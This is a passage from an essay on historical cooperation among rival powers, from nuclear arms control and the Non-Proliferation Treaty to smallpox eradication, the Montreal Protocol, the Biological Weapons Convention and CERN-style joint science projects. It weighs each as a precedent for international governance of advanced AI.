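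American leaders were not very committed either. By mid-1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, they had stopped expecting agreement and were negotiating for propaganda. Part of the reason was overconfidence. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up, and he used secrecy to keep others from questioning him. A government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to make concessions to end the race. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Secrecy also kept American planners from knowing how many bombs they had. In one war plan of January 1946, they assumed 196 when the country had about seven.

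Common control might have failed even if both governments had sincerely wanted it, because the inspections that would have reassured Washington would also have shown it what to attack in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had reason to fear such an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive war while the Soviet Union had no bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was not a militarist, argued that the United States should threaten one.

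Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. They doubt that clearer thinking or better procedures would have saved the plan. The plan might have succeeded if the two powers had been equal in military strength, if Stalin had died in 1945, or if both governments had been far more frightened of an arms race. They acknowledge that this is one case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. Still, their conclusion is discouraging for Rufo Guerreschi's coalition, which is counting on a better method of making treaties.

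They are more hopeful about how such an idea can gain support. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had officially adopted a plan that would normally have seemed naive. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would help him negotiate with the Soviets, and turned to international control when it did not. But supporters like Byrnes and Baruch gave up the idea easily, so a leader's endorsement of a sweeping plan for AI would be weak evidence that he would make sacrifices for it.

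### What rivals accepted instead

By 1953 both superpowers had many bombs, and neither could hope to abolish the other's. President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, and it became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The Authority in the 1946 plan would have owned dangerous plants, but the IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The superpowers accepted it because it left their own bomb factories alone. It also let them court developing countries with reactors and training.

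Technology shared for peaceful use also helped India make its first nuclear explosive, in 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports a judgement that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also created many of the institutions that now limit it. AI developers would face a similar risk if they shared powerful models with countries that promised to use them peacefully.

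The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began discussing an end to nuclear tests in 1958. They disagreed mainly about underground tests, which can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered two or three. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both more willing to reach an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in the summer of 1963 their negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks.

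They managed this by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from outside by their radioactive debris and other signs. Public alarm about fallout also helped, since parents in both countries had reason to worry about radioactive strontium in milk. The treaty worked well as a health measure but did much less to limit weapons, because both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. China and France refused to sign, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964.

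The Cuban crisis is the best example of fear leading to agreement, but other crises had the opposite effect. Disputes over Iran and Turkey in 1946, along with a Soviet spy scandal, helped turn American officials against international control. The shock of the first Soviet bomb in 1949 pushed the United States into building the hydrogen bomb. During the Berlin crisis in 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests after both sides had paused them for almost three years. In 1962, by contrast, the same danger had frightened both leaders, neither had won outright, and their experts had already worked on a treaty for four years. An AI disaster that looked like one country's fault, or showed that a rival was ahead, might well speed up a race.

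Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Both superpowers wanted to prevent this, since each new nuclear state would make war harder to control and might be allied with its rival. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep West Germany from ever getting the bomb. The superpowers' joint draft became the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970.

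The treaty is an openly unequal bargain. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. Everyone else promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. This is a loose form of benefit sharing, in which states that do not develop a technology are guaranteed part of what it yields. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament "in good faith", with no deadline.

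The countries without nuclear weapons gave up the most, for different reasons. Many didn't want the weapons and wanted to be sure that their neighbours wouldn't get them either. Others had American protection, and some came under American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan started secret weapons work and stopped when the United States found out. On the third test, then, the treaty resulted partly from common interest and partly from the power of the states that wrote it.

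The Non-Proliferation Treaty has nonetheless lasted for more than half a century. Vermeer counts only ten countries that have ever built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. Nobody can say how many there would have been without the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded and the Baruch Plan did not. They argue that the Soviet Union saw Baruch's offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By 1968 each superpower could destroy the other, so both could support rules that kept things as they were. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers agree on what a stable balance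 would look like. Their explanation fits the superpowers better than the other signatories, who accepted a permanent disadvantage.

### Limits on missiles and warheads

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and neither could expect to disarm the other in a first strike. Both had satellites that could count missile silos. They could therefore agree to numerical limits without accepting inferiority or letting in inspectors.

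| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers, frozen for five years | Warheads on each missile, bombers | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Offensive weapons | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, all destroyed | Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
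| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers for each side | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage | Expired in 2026 |

SALT I left the two sides free to compete where satellites couldn't check. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so both sides put several warheads on each missile and could soon hit far more targets. The treaty on missile defences was a greater concession, because each government agreed to leave most of its people exposed to a nuclear attack. They accepted this because a working defence would have led the other side to build more missiles.

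The INF Treaty does best on the second test. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and the Soviet missiles were modern weapons that Moscow could have kept. Mikhail Gorbachev had selfish reasons to agree. He wanted to spend less on the military, and the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He also let American inspectors take up permanent posts outside a Soviet missile factory, which Stalin never would have accepted.

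### After New START

New START, the last of these agreements, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Both governments said they still kept to the treaty's numerical limits.

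Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer. He had called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), US official Thomas DiNanno argues that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer makes sense. Russia replies that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France.

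China refuses to join arms talks while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, which have about 4,000 warheads each, as Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports. Limits that kept the current proportions would make China's inferiority permanent, and the Soviet Union made roughly the same complaint in 1946. Equal limits would let China build up, leaving the United States facing two rivals with twice as many weapons combined. Talks on AI could run into the same problem because the United States has a large lead in computing capacity.

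The two militaries restored regular high-level contact in February, but a replacement treaty has made little progress. In August Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks in the current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump said on 19 October that he was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi at a summit the following month (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO still described a treaty among all the nuclear powers as only a possibility (RIA Novosti, *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026).

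### Common interest or stalemate?

The campaign group ControlAI says in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT talks showed "even bitter rivals could find ways to cooperate" on matters of survival. Rivals did take part, so arms control passes the first test more clearly than anything in the Apollo programme or the vaccine effort. A sceptic would answer that the superpowers merely formalised a stalemate, limiting competition that neither could win, still competing in whatever the treaties left out, and dropping the limits when the balance between them changed.

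The sceptic is mostly right about SALT I. But a pure stalemate would not explain why Gorbachev gave up more than twice as many missiles as Reagan, or why the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today. Much of that fall came after the Cold War, when the rivalry had eased. The agreements divide fairly neatly on the fourth test. The ban on atmospheric tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have outlasted many crises, while every limit in the table has ended. Unlike a ban on atmospheric tests, a limit on warheads depends on the balance of power, which keeps shifting.

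The two readings can also be combined, because a stalemate can change what each side gains from racing. In the earlier example with no risk of catastrophe, racing alone was worth 4 and joint restraint 3, so both sides raced. Suppose instead that each side can always retaliate, so even a much larger arsenal cannot win a war, and racing alone is worth only 2. A government that trusts its rival to hold back then does better by holding back too. The lower payoff from racing alone turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even if neither government cares more about humanity.

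Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that AI will produce a stalemate of this kind. Once a country can be sure of retaliating, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. They also note that the leaders of 1946 had seen two cities destroyed. The United States and China might have to agree on limits while each still thinks it could win, and before any disaster has shown them the danger.

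## When have rivals worked together against a common danger?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked against smallpox and the loss of the ozone layer during the Cold War. Nobody wanted either one, whereas nuclear weapons are dangerous because governments own them and might use them. The two countries also agreed in 1972 to give up biological weapons, but the Soviet Union broke that promise on an enormous scale and prepared smallpox, among other diseases, for use in war.

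### Smallpox

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. By the mid-twentieth century, vaccination had driven smallpox out of Europe and North America, but the disease was still widespread in South Asia, Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked WHO's annual assembly in Minneapolis to eradicate smallpox worldwide. The historian Erez Manela writes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that no Soviet delegation had attended the assembly before. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, but travellers still brought in hundreds of cases a year from countries such as Iran and Afghanistan. Zhdanov argued that every country had to keep vaccinating as long as the disease survived anywhere, so a worldwide campaign would be cheaper than vaccinating forever. He promised 25 million doses a year of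 a freeze-dried vaccine that could survive tropical heat.

The United States showed little interest in the smallpox programme for seven years. It was paying for a WHO malaria campaign that had no role for the Soviet Union and that Moscow saw as a bid for influence. The smallpox programme had only $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In *Re-assessing the Foundations*, Bhattacharya and Campani (2020) think historians have neglected these years, when national campaigns reduced the disease and gave governments a reason to continue.

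By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing because mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide DDT. The war in Vietnam was also damaging America's reputation in poorer countries, and President Johnson wanted to show his commitment to international cooperation. That May he said the United States was ready to help end smallpox by 1975. American officials told the world that such health programmes rose above the Cold War, but some told audiences at home that the programmes would help America win it. One official argued that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty".

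The larger campaign only just won approval. Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist who ran it, recalls in Henderson and Klepac (2013), *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, that the plan passed in 1966 with 60 votes when it needed 58. Under the plan, WHO would pay $2.4 million a year and ask governments for the rest.

Mass vaccination alone had not worked. In India and parts of Africa, according to *Smallpox*, health workers had given more vaccinations than there were people in the census, but much of the vaccine was too poor to protect anyone. Stopping the spread this way was hard even with good vaccine. If each patient infects five others in a population without immunity, more than 80% of people must be immune at the same time to stop the spread, and each birth adds another person without immunity.

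The campaign therefore added a method called surveillance and containment. Clinics reported their cases every week, and a small team went to each outbreak, vaccinated everyone nearby and searched for more patients. This is now called ring vaccination, because the immune people form a ring around each patient that the virus cannot get past. Smallpox was unusually well suited to this method because the virus lived only in humans, nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, and people without symptoms did not pass it on.

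In India, reports of smallpox arrived too late, so 130,000 health workers searched villages and eventually individual houses. In Indonesia, one worker could map the outbreaks over a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it. A new forked needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and people could learn to use it in 15 minutes. The campaign also had to overcome resistance, and some teams vaccinated people by force.

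The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A commission of scientists from 19 countries certified the disease's eradication in December 1979, and WHO's assembly declared it eradicated in May 1980. The commission included both Americans and Soviets. Google Arts & Culture identifies one of the Soviets, Pyotr Burgasov, in a photograph of the members.

### Who paid for eradication

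*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, part of WHO's official history, puts foreign support for the smallpox eradication campaign at about $98 million from 1967 to 1979. WHO's budget provided $34 million. The United States gave a further $25 million, Sweden $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million.

The Soviet figure is misleadingly low because most of the Soviet contribution was vaccine. The accounts recorded donated vaccine at an average of $17 per thousand doses, though it cost industrialised countries $30 to $40 to make. Manela counts nearly 1.7 billion Soviet doses, some from before 1967, against fewer than 200 million American ones. At $30 to $40 per thousand, the Soviet doses would have cost $50 million to $70 million. The countries where smallpox was still spreading spent about $200 million themselves, according to the Center for Global Development, and supplied most of the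 150,000 or so field workers.

American staff ran much of the smallpox eradication work in West and Central Africa, while Soviet specialists trained in Moscow before going abroad. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta shared the analysis of samples. The Soviet government had wanted a Russian in charge and at first objected to Henderson, but a Soviet official later told him that they had looked into his background and would support him. Henderson publicly credited the Soviet Union with starting the programme and dealt with bad batches of Soviet vaccine in private.

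The historian Erez Manela suspects that D. A. Henderson, who led WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, made US-Soviet cooperation sound smoother than it was. Manela thinks the cooperation worked partly because political leaders approved the campaign and then gave it little attention, which left health officials free to run it. Both superpowers could also give the credit to WHO, which was neutral, though neither would have given it to the other.

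The smallpox campaign did not require either superpower to make its own people wait for vaccine, as sharing COVID-19 vaccines through COVAX would have. It also saved money. Every 26 days, the United States saves as much as it contributed to the whole campaign, because it no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it. Yet the campaign was short of money until the end. In February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia, Henderson warned that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May. WHO's account in *Lessons and Benefits* attributes the shortage largely to doubts about eradication after the failure against malaria. Governments may not pay for something that benefits them all if they don't believe it will work.

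### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and were neither flammable nor toxic. In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that escaped CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, because nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

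The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry resisted wider limits. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised to stop if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. For years it said the evidence was too weak, and it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely.

In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this ozone hole, and it alarmed the public. Governments met in Montreal in September 1987 and agreed to limit CFCs while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole.

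DuPont had backed international limits a year earlier, partly for commercial reasons. It feared that the United States would regulate CFCs on its own and leave foreign competitors free to sell them. Substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them unless the law restricted CFCs. CFCs also brought in only a small part of DuPont's revenue. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether.

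The Reagan administration was divided over whether to cut CFCs. The interior secretary reportedly suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that cuts would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoiding cancer deaths over many decades, at a cost of about $21 billion, even if no other country made them. The benefit estimate depends heavily on the value placed on lives saved far in the future, but the cuts would still be worthwhile if it were ten times too high. Cutting CFCs was in the United States' interest whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

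### How the Montreal Protocol works

Other countries had less to gain from acting alone, so negotiators gave them further reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol first required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by about the end of the century, and gave developing countries ten more years to comply. Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and later importing certain products that contained CFCs.

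Trade restrictions can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which a country does better to join if enough others have joined. Suppose that cutting CFCs costs a country 3 units and its own cuts bring it only 1 unit of benefit. Without trade restrictions, it does better by staying out, whatever the others do. Now suppose that each member bans trade with outsiders, and each ban costs an outsider half a unit. With three members, an outsider loses 1.5 units, which is less than the net cost of joining (2 units). With five, it loses 2.5 units and does better to join.

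China and India still objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay to repair it. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of converting factories in developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The Soviet Union had joined earlier, after the negotiators let it count factories already under construction in its five-year plan.

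The treaty is also easy to tighten. If members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing members can speed up cuts to chemicals already listed, and the decision binds everyone. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. Industrialised countries agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

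The arrangement has survived serious trouble. Russia missed the 1996 deadline after the Soviet collapse, and foreign donors paid it to close its CFC factories. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, which they could detect from air samples without inspecting factories. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions soon fell sharply.

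Every country in the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its members have ended about 99% of their production and use of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The UN-backed assessment published in January 2023 projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep to current policies. Recovery takes so long because CFCs already in the air last for decades.

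### Biological weapons

Governments banned the use of biological weapons in war in 1925, but they could still make and store them. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to acquire, so a strong country had good reason to want nobody to have them.

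The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, making or storing biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has to allow peaceful uses because laboratories need live germs to develop vaccines, so much of the evidence of a violation concerns what people intend to do with the germs. Unlike the agreements on civilian nuclear technology, the treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

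The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose institutes worked on vaccines and drugs as cover for research on anthrax, plague and other diseases. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had hidden their own programme rather than ended it, while leading scientists saw a chance to get money for modern biology. The treaty gave neither side a reliable way to check what the other was doing.

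In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons programme after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

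Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, gave the best-known account of the smallpox weapon. He said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled tonnes of the virus, using a strain that Soviet doctors had brought back from India while helping to eradicate the disease there. Some experts think he exaggerated the scale of the programme, but other evidence supports the claim that the military worked on smallpox. An outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk in 1971 killed three people, and Burgasov, the Soviet member of the eradication commission, said thirty years later that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused it. Igor Domaradskij, another scientist in the programme, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov himself had chaired the secret council that guided its research.

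Soviet help with eradication was still genuine, since the vaccine saved people whatever the army was doing. But the superpowers' common interest in ending smallpox did not lead the Soviet Union to give it up as a weapon, even though some of the same people were involved in both efforts. The two aims were compatible because helping other countries get rid of the disease did not require the Soviet Union to give up its weapon.

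Eradicating smallpox may even have made it more useful as a weapon. Countries then stopped vaccinating, so each year more people had no immunity. A similar problem could arise if most countries stopped developing superintelligence, because any country that carried on in secret would face less competition.

After eradication, other laboratories destroyed or handed over their smallpox virus until only two official collections remained, in Atlanta and Moscow. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov (2017), in *40 Years without Smallpox*, report that a WHO committee decided in 1986 that both should be destroyed. The United States and Russia still keep the virus, officially for research on tests, vaccines and drugs. Russia moved its stock in 1994 to VECTOR, a Siberian institute that had belonged to Biopreparat.

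Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. The United States rejected a draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose commercial and defence secrets. In September 2025 Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. Such a system would have to distinguish weapons laboratories from vaccine laboratories, which is difficult even for inspectors on site.

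### What made the difference

The table applies the four tests to the three cases.

| Test | Smallpox eradication | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did rivals take part? | Yes, with money, vaccine and staff | Yes, including the Soviet Union and later China | Yes, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Did any give up an advantage? | No | Some, mainly cheap chemicals and sales | The United States gave up weapons it valued little; the Soviet Union kept its own |
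| Did the common interest do the work? | Largely, though prestige helped | Largely, with help from payments, trade penalties and commercial interests | It helped produce the treaty but did not secure compliance |
| Did it last under strain? | Yes, until the disease was gone | Yes, for nearly four decades | The treaty survived, but Soviet compliance never began |

The successful efforts, against smallpox and CFCs, offered little reward for cheating. No state could gain power by letting its own people catch smallpox, and a country that secretly made CFCs gained only some cheap refrigerant. A country that secretly made biological weapons might hope to gain a military advantage. Violations were also easier to detect with smallpox and CFCs, because smallpox patients had a rash and CFCs could be measured in the air. The Montreal Protocol provided for paying reluctant countries to comply and restricting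 trade with those that refused to join, while the Biological Weapons Convention provided for neither.

Climate change shows that an obvious danger and visible emissions are not enough to secure cooperation when restraint is expensive. Nearly every government accepted in 1992 that it should prevent dangerous warming, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, so replacing them means rebuilding much of the economy, whereas CFCs came from a small number of factories. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left the agreement twice. Uncertainty about how much warming would trigger the worst damage may weaken cooperation further, as experiments with uncertain thresholds suggest. Grey and Segerie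 warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that coordination over AI can fail in the same way, even if everyone agrees on the problem.

The Soviet record on smallpox suggests that a government's help with AI safety research, however genuine, would be poor evidence that it was keeping a promise not to build superintelligence.

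## Have rivals built advanced technology together?

Unlike the campaigns to eliminate smallpox and CFCs, an AI project shared by rivals would aim to build something. People who propose such a project usually point to four precedents. CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva. The International Space Station (ISS) has housed Americans and Russians in orbit since 2000. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The Human Genome Project read the sequence of human DNA between 1990 and 2003.

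How closely these projects resemble AI depends on what a country could have gained by owning the product alone, and on whether rivals joined while their contest was still serious or after it had eased.

| | CERN | ISS | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Twelve European countries at first | United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and 11 European countries | China, EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, United States | Laboratories in six countries, including China |
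| Main motive | Physics that no European country could afford alone | Saving a costly American project and employing Russian engineers | Better superpower relations and shared research costs | Medicine and basic biology |
| Money | Over a billion Swiss francs a year | Over $100 billion, mostly American | Well over €20 billion | About $3.8 billion from the US Congress, plus other countries' shares |
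| Result | The world's leading particle physics laboratory | Continuous crews since November 2000 | Still unfinished | Complete in 2003, two years early |
| Power for a sole owner at the time | Little | Little | Little for decades | Some commercial power, through patents |
| When rivals joined | After the war between them | After the Cold War | As the Cold War began to ease | China joined in 1999, when little was at stake between states |

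### CERN

European physicists wanted a shared laboratory because progress depended on ever more energetic accelerators, and the cost had outgrown universities and then small countries, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a multinational laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in 1949, and the American physicist Isidor Rabi soon took up the idea, according to Seifert in *all sounds good except when you look*. Rabi also had American interests in mind, and the historian John Krige argues that he wanted Western Europe to be scientifically strong in the Cold War and West German physicists to work alongside their neighbours.

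CERN opened in 1954, nine years after the end of the Second World War, in which some of its members had fought each other. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* describes the founders as countries that could not match American or Soviet science on their own. By 1954, most of the former enemies were on the same side in the Cold War. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956.

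CERN's treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so no member could gain much at another's expense. The laboratory's most valuable product, the World Wide Web, was unexpected, and CERN gave it away in 1993. Its members might have been less generous if they had foreseen its value.

Physicists from CERN and the Soviet Union worked together from the 1960s and continued after the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. But within weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024, which affected about 500 scientists at Russian institutions. It kept its agreement with the Dubna laboratory, over Ukraine's objections. Pure research did not protect the partnership from politics, and may have made it easier to end, because neither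 side depended on the other to keep its equipment running.

### The International Space Station

The United States planned a space station with its allies in 1984, partly as an answer to Soviet stations. By 1993 the project was far over budget, and in June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. President Bill Clinton brought Russia in later that year. Russia had more experience with long spaceflights than any other country and badly needed money. American officials also hoped the work would keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran.

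NASA paid Russia about $400 million for joint flights and other early work. In the same period, Russia agreed to limit a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. Russia made this concession under threat of American sanctions and with the prospect of the station contract, so the case is weak on the third test. The cooperation also came after the rivalry had ended, since the Soviet Union had collapsed two years before. While the Soviet Union existed, Apollo-Soyuz was the only joint flight with crews.

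The partners then built a station that neither side could easily run alone. Russian engines kept it from sinking into the atmosphere, while American solar panels supplied most of the power. The United States retired its Space Shuttle in 2011, and until 2020 American astronauts could reach the station only on Russian spacecraft.

In February 2022 Dmitry Rogozin, who ran the Russian space agency, responded to American sanctions by asking who would stop the ISS from falling on the United States or Europe. But in July the American and Russian agencies agreed to keep carrying each other's crews, and Russia later committed to the station until 2028. Leaving would have ended Russia's human spaceflight programme for years, because it had no other station to go to. The ISS therefore does well on the fourth test, though probably more because of its engineering than any sense of common purpose. The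 United States has since tested other ways of raising the station's orbit, which makes it less dependent on Russia.

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress authorises it or NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that it poses no security risk. Representative Frank Wolf, after whom the amendment is named, cited espionage and human rights. Congress has kept renewing the rule, and China finished its own station in 2022. The United States accepted Russia, a weakened former rival, but excluded China as its power grew, which is a discouraging precedent for a joint AI laboratory.

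### ITER

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as the Sun does. ITER is meant to heat hydrogen to about 150 million degrees inside a ring of magnets and produce ten times as much power as it puts into the fuel. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985. Their countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other, so ITER has the strongest claim of the four projects to have begun during a serious rivalry.

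Fusion was a fairly safe subject to choose, because neither leader was offering the other anything that could soon shift the balance of power. A working power station was decades away. Governments had declassified this kind of fusion research in 1958, and British scientists had gone to Moscow in 1969 to check the results of the Soviet machine on which ITER's design is based.

The United States left the project in the late 1990s because of its cost and came back in 2003, the year China joined. Seven members signed the final agreement in 2006. Each receives all the knowledge the project produces, and each insisted on making some of the parts so that its own companies would learn how. Factories on three continents therefore make components that have to fit together to within millimetres, and some that did not fit took years to repair.

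In 2006 ITER's members expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and to start the machine in 2016. In 2024 its managers moved the start of research to 2034 and the first experiments with the full fusion fuel to 2039. Nobody can give an exact total cost because the members mostly contribute parts rather than money. Russia has remained a member since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and one of the giant magnets it supplied reached France early in 2023. ITER's cooperation with Russia has held up better than CERN's, but ITER has not yet produced anything a member might want to keep for itself.

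### The Human Genome Project

Of the four projects, only the genome project had a product with obvious commercial value while the work was under way. A company that was first to sequence a useful gene could seek a patent or charge for the data. In February 1996 the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours. Scientists and their funders made this agreement, although Stanford Social Innovation Review describes it as one between governments. It was meant in part to stop anyone, including the people who made it, from claiming the genome as property.

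The public project's serious rival was a company, Celera. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that Celera, his new firm, would sequence the human genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's cost. Celera planned to sell early access to its data and to patent some genes. It could also use the public laboratories' data as soon as they were released, while the laboratories had no such access to Celera's. The Stanford Social Innovation Review essay calls the company's programme "complementary", which understates the competition. The public laboratories responded by bringing their target forward from 2005 to 2003. Clinton announced the two drafts together in June 2000, as a tie, though the groups published separately.

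The genome sequence ended up public because the public laboratories had enough money to sequence everything themselves. The economist Heidi Williams later found that genes Celera had held under its own terms had 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. The project is therefore good evidence that sharing helped science, but weak evidence of how rival states behave, because China did about 1 percent of the sequencing and no government expected the genome to give it power over another.

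### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Belfield thinks the main flaw in comparing AI with CERN, ITER or the space station is that those projects lack military uses. The label "CERN for AI" has still become popular, though people use it for quite different things. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes three meanings: a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause elsewhere, a new public laboratory that builds its own models, and a centre for safety research.

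The safety centre is closest to the original CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving leading researchers shared computing power and access to advanced models so that they can work on reducing the risks. They warn that companies might not let the centre study their best models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where those models are made. Chatham House also thinks such a body would need privileged access to company models. Rivals could join a centre like this without giving up much, but it would not slow anyone's AI development.

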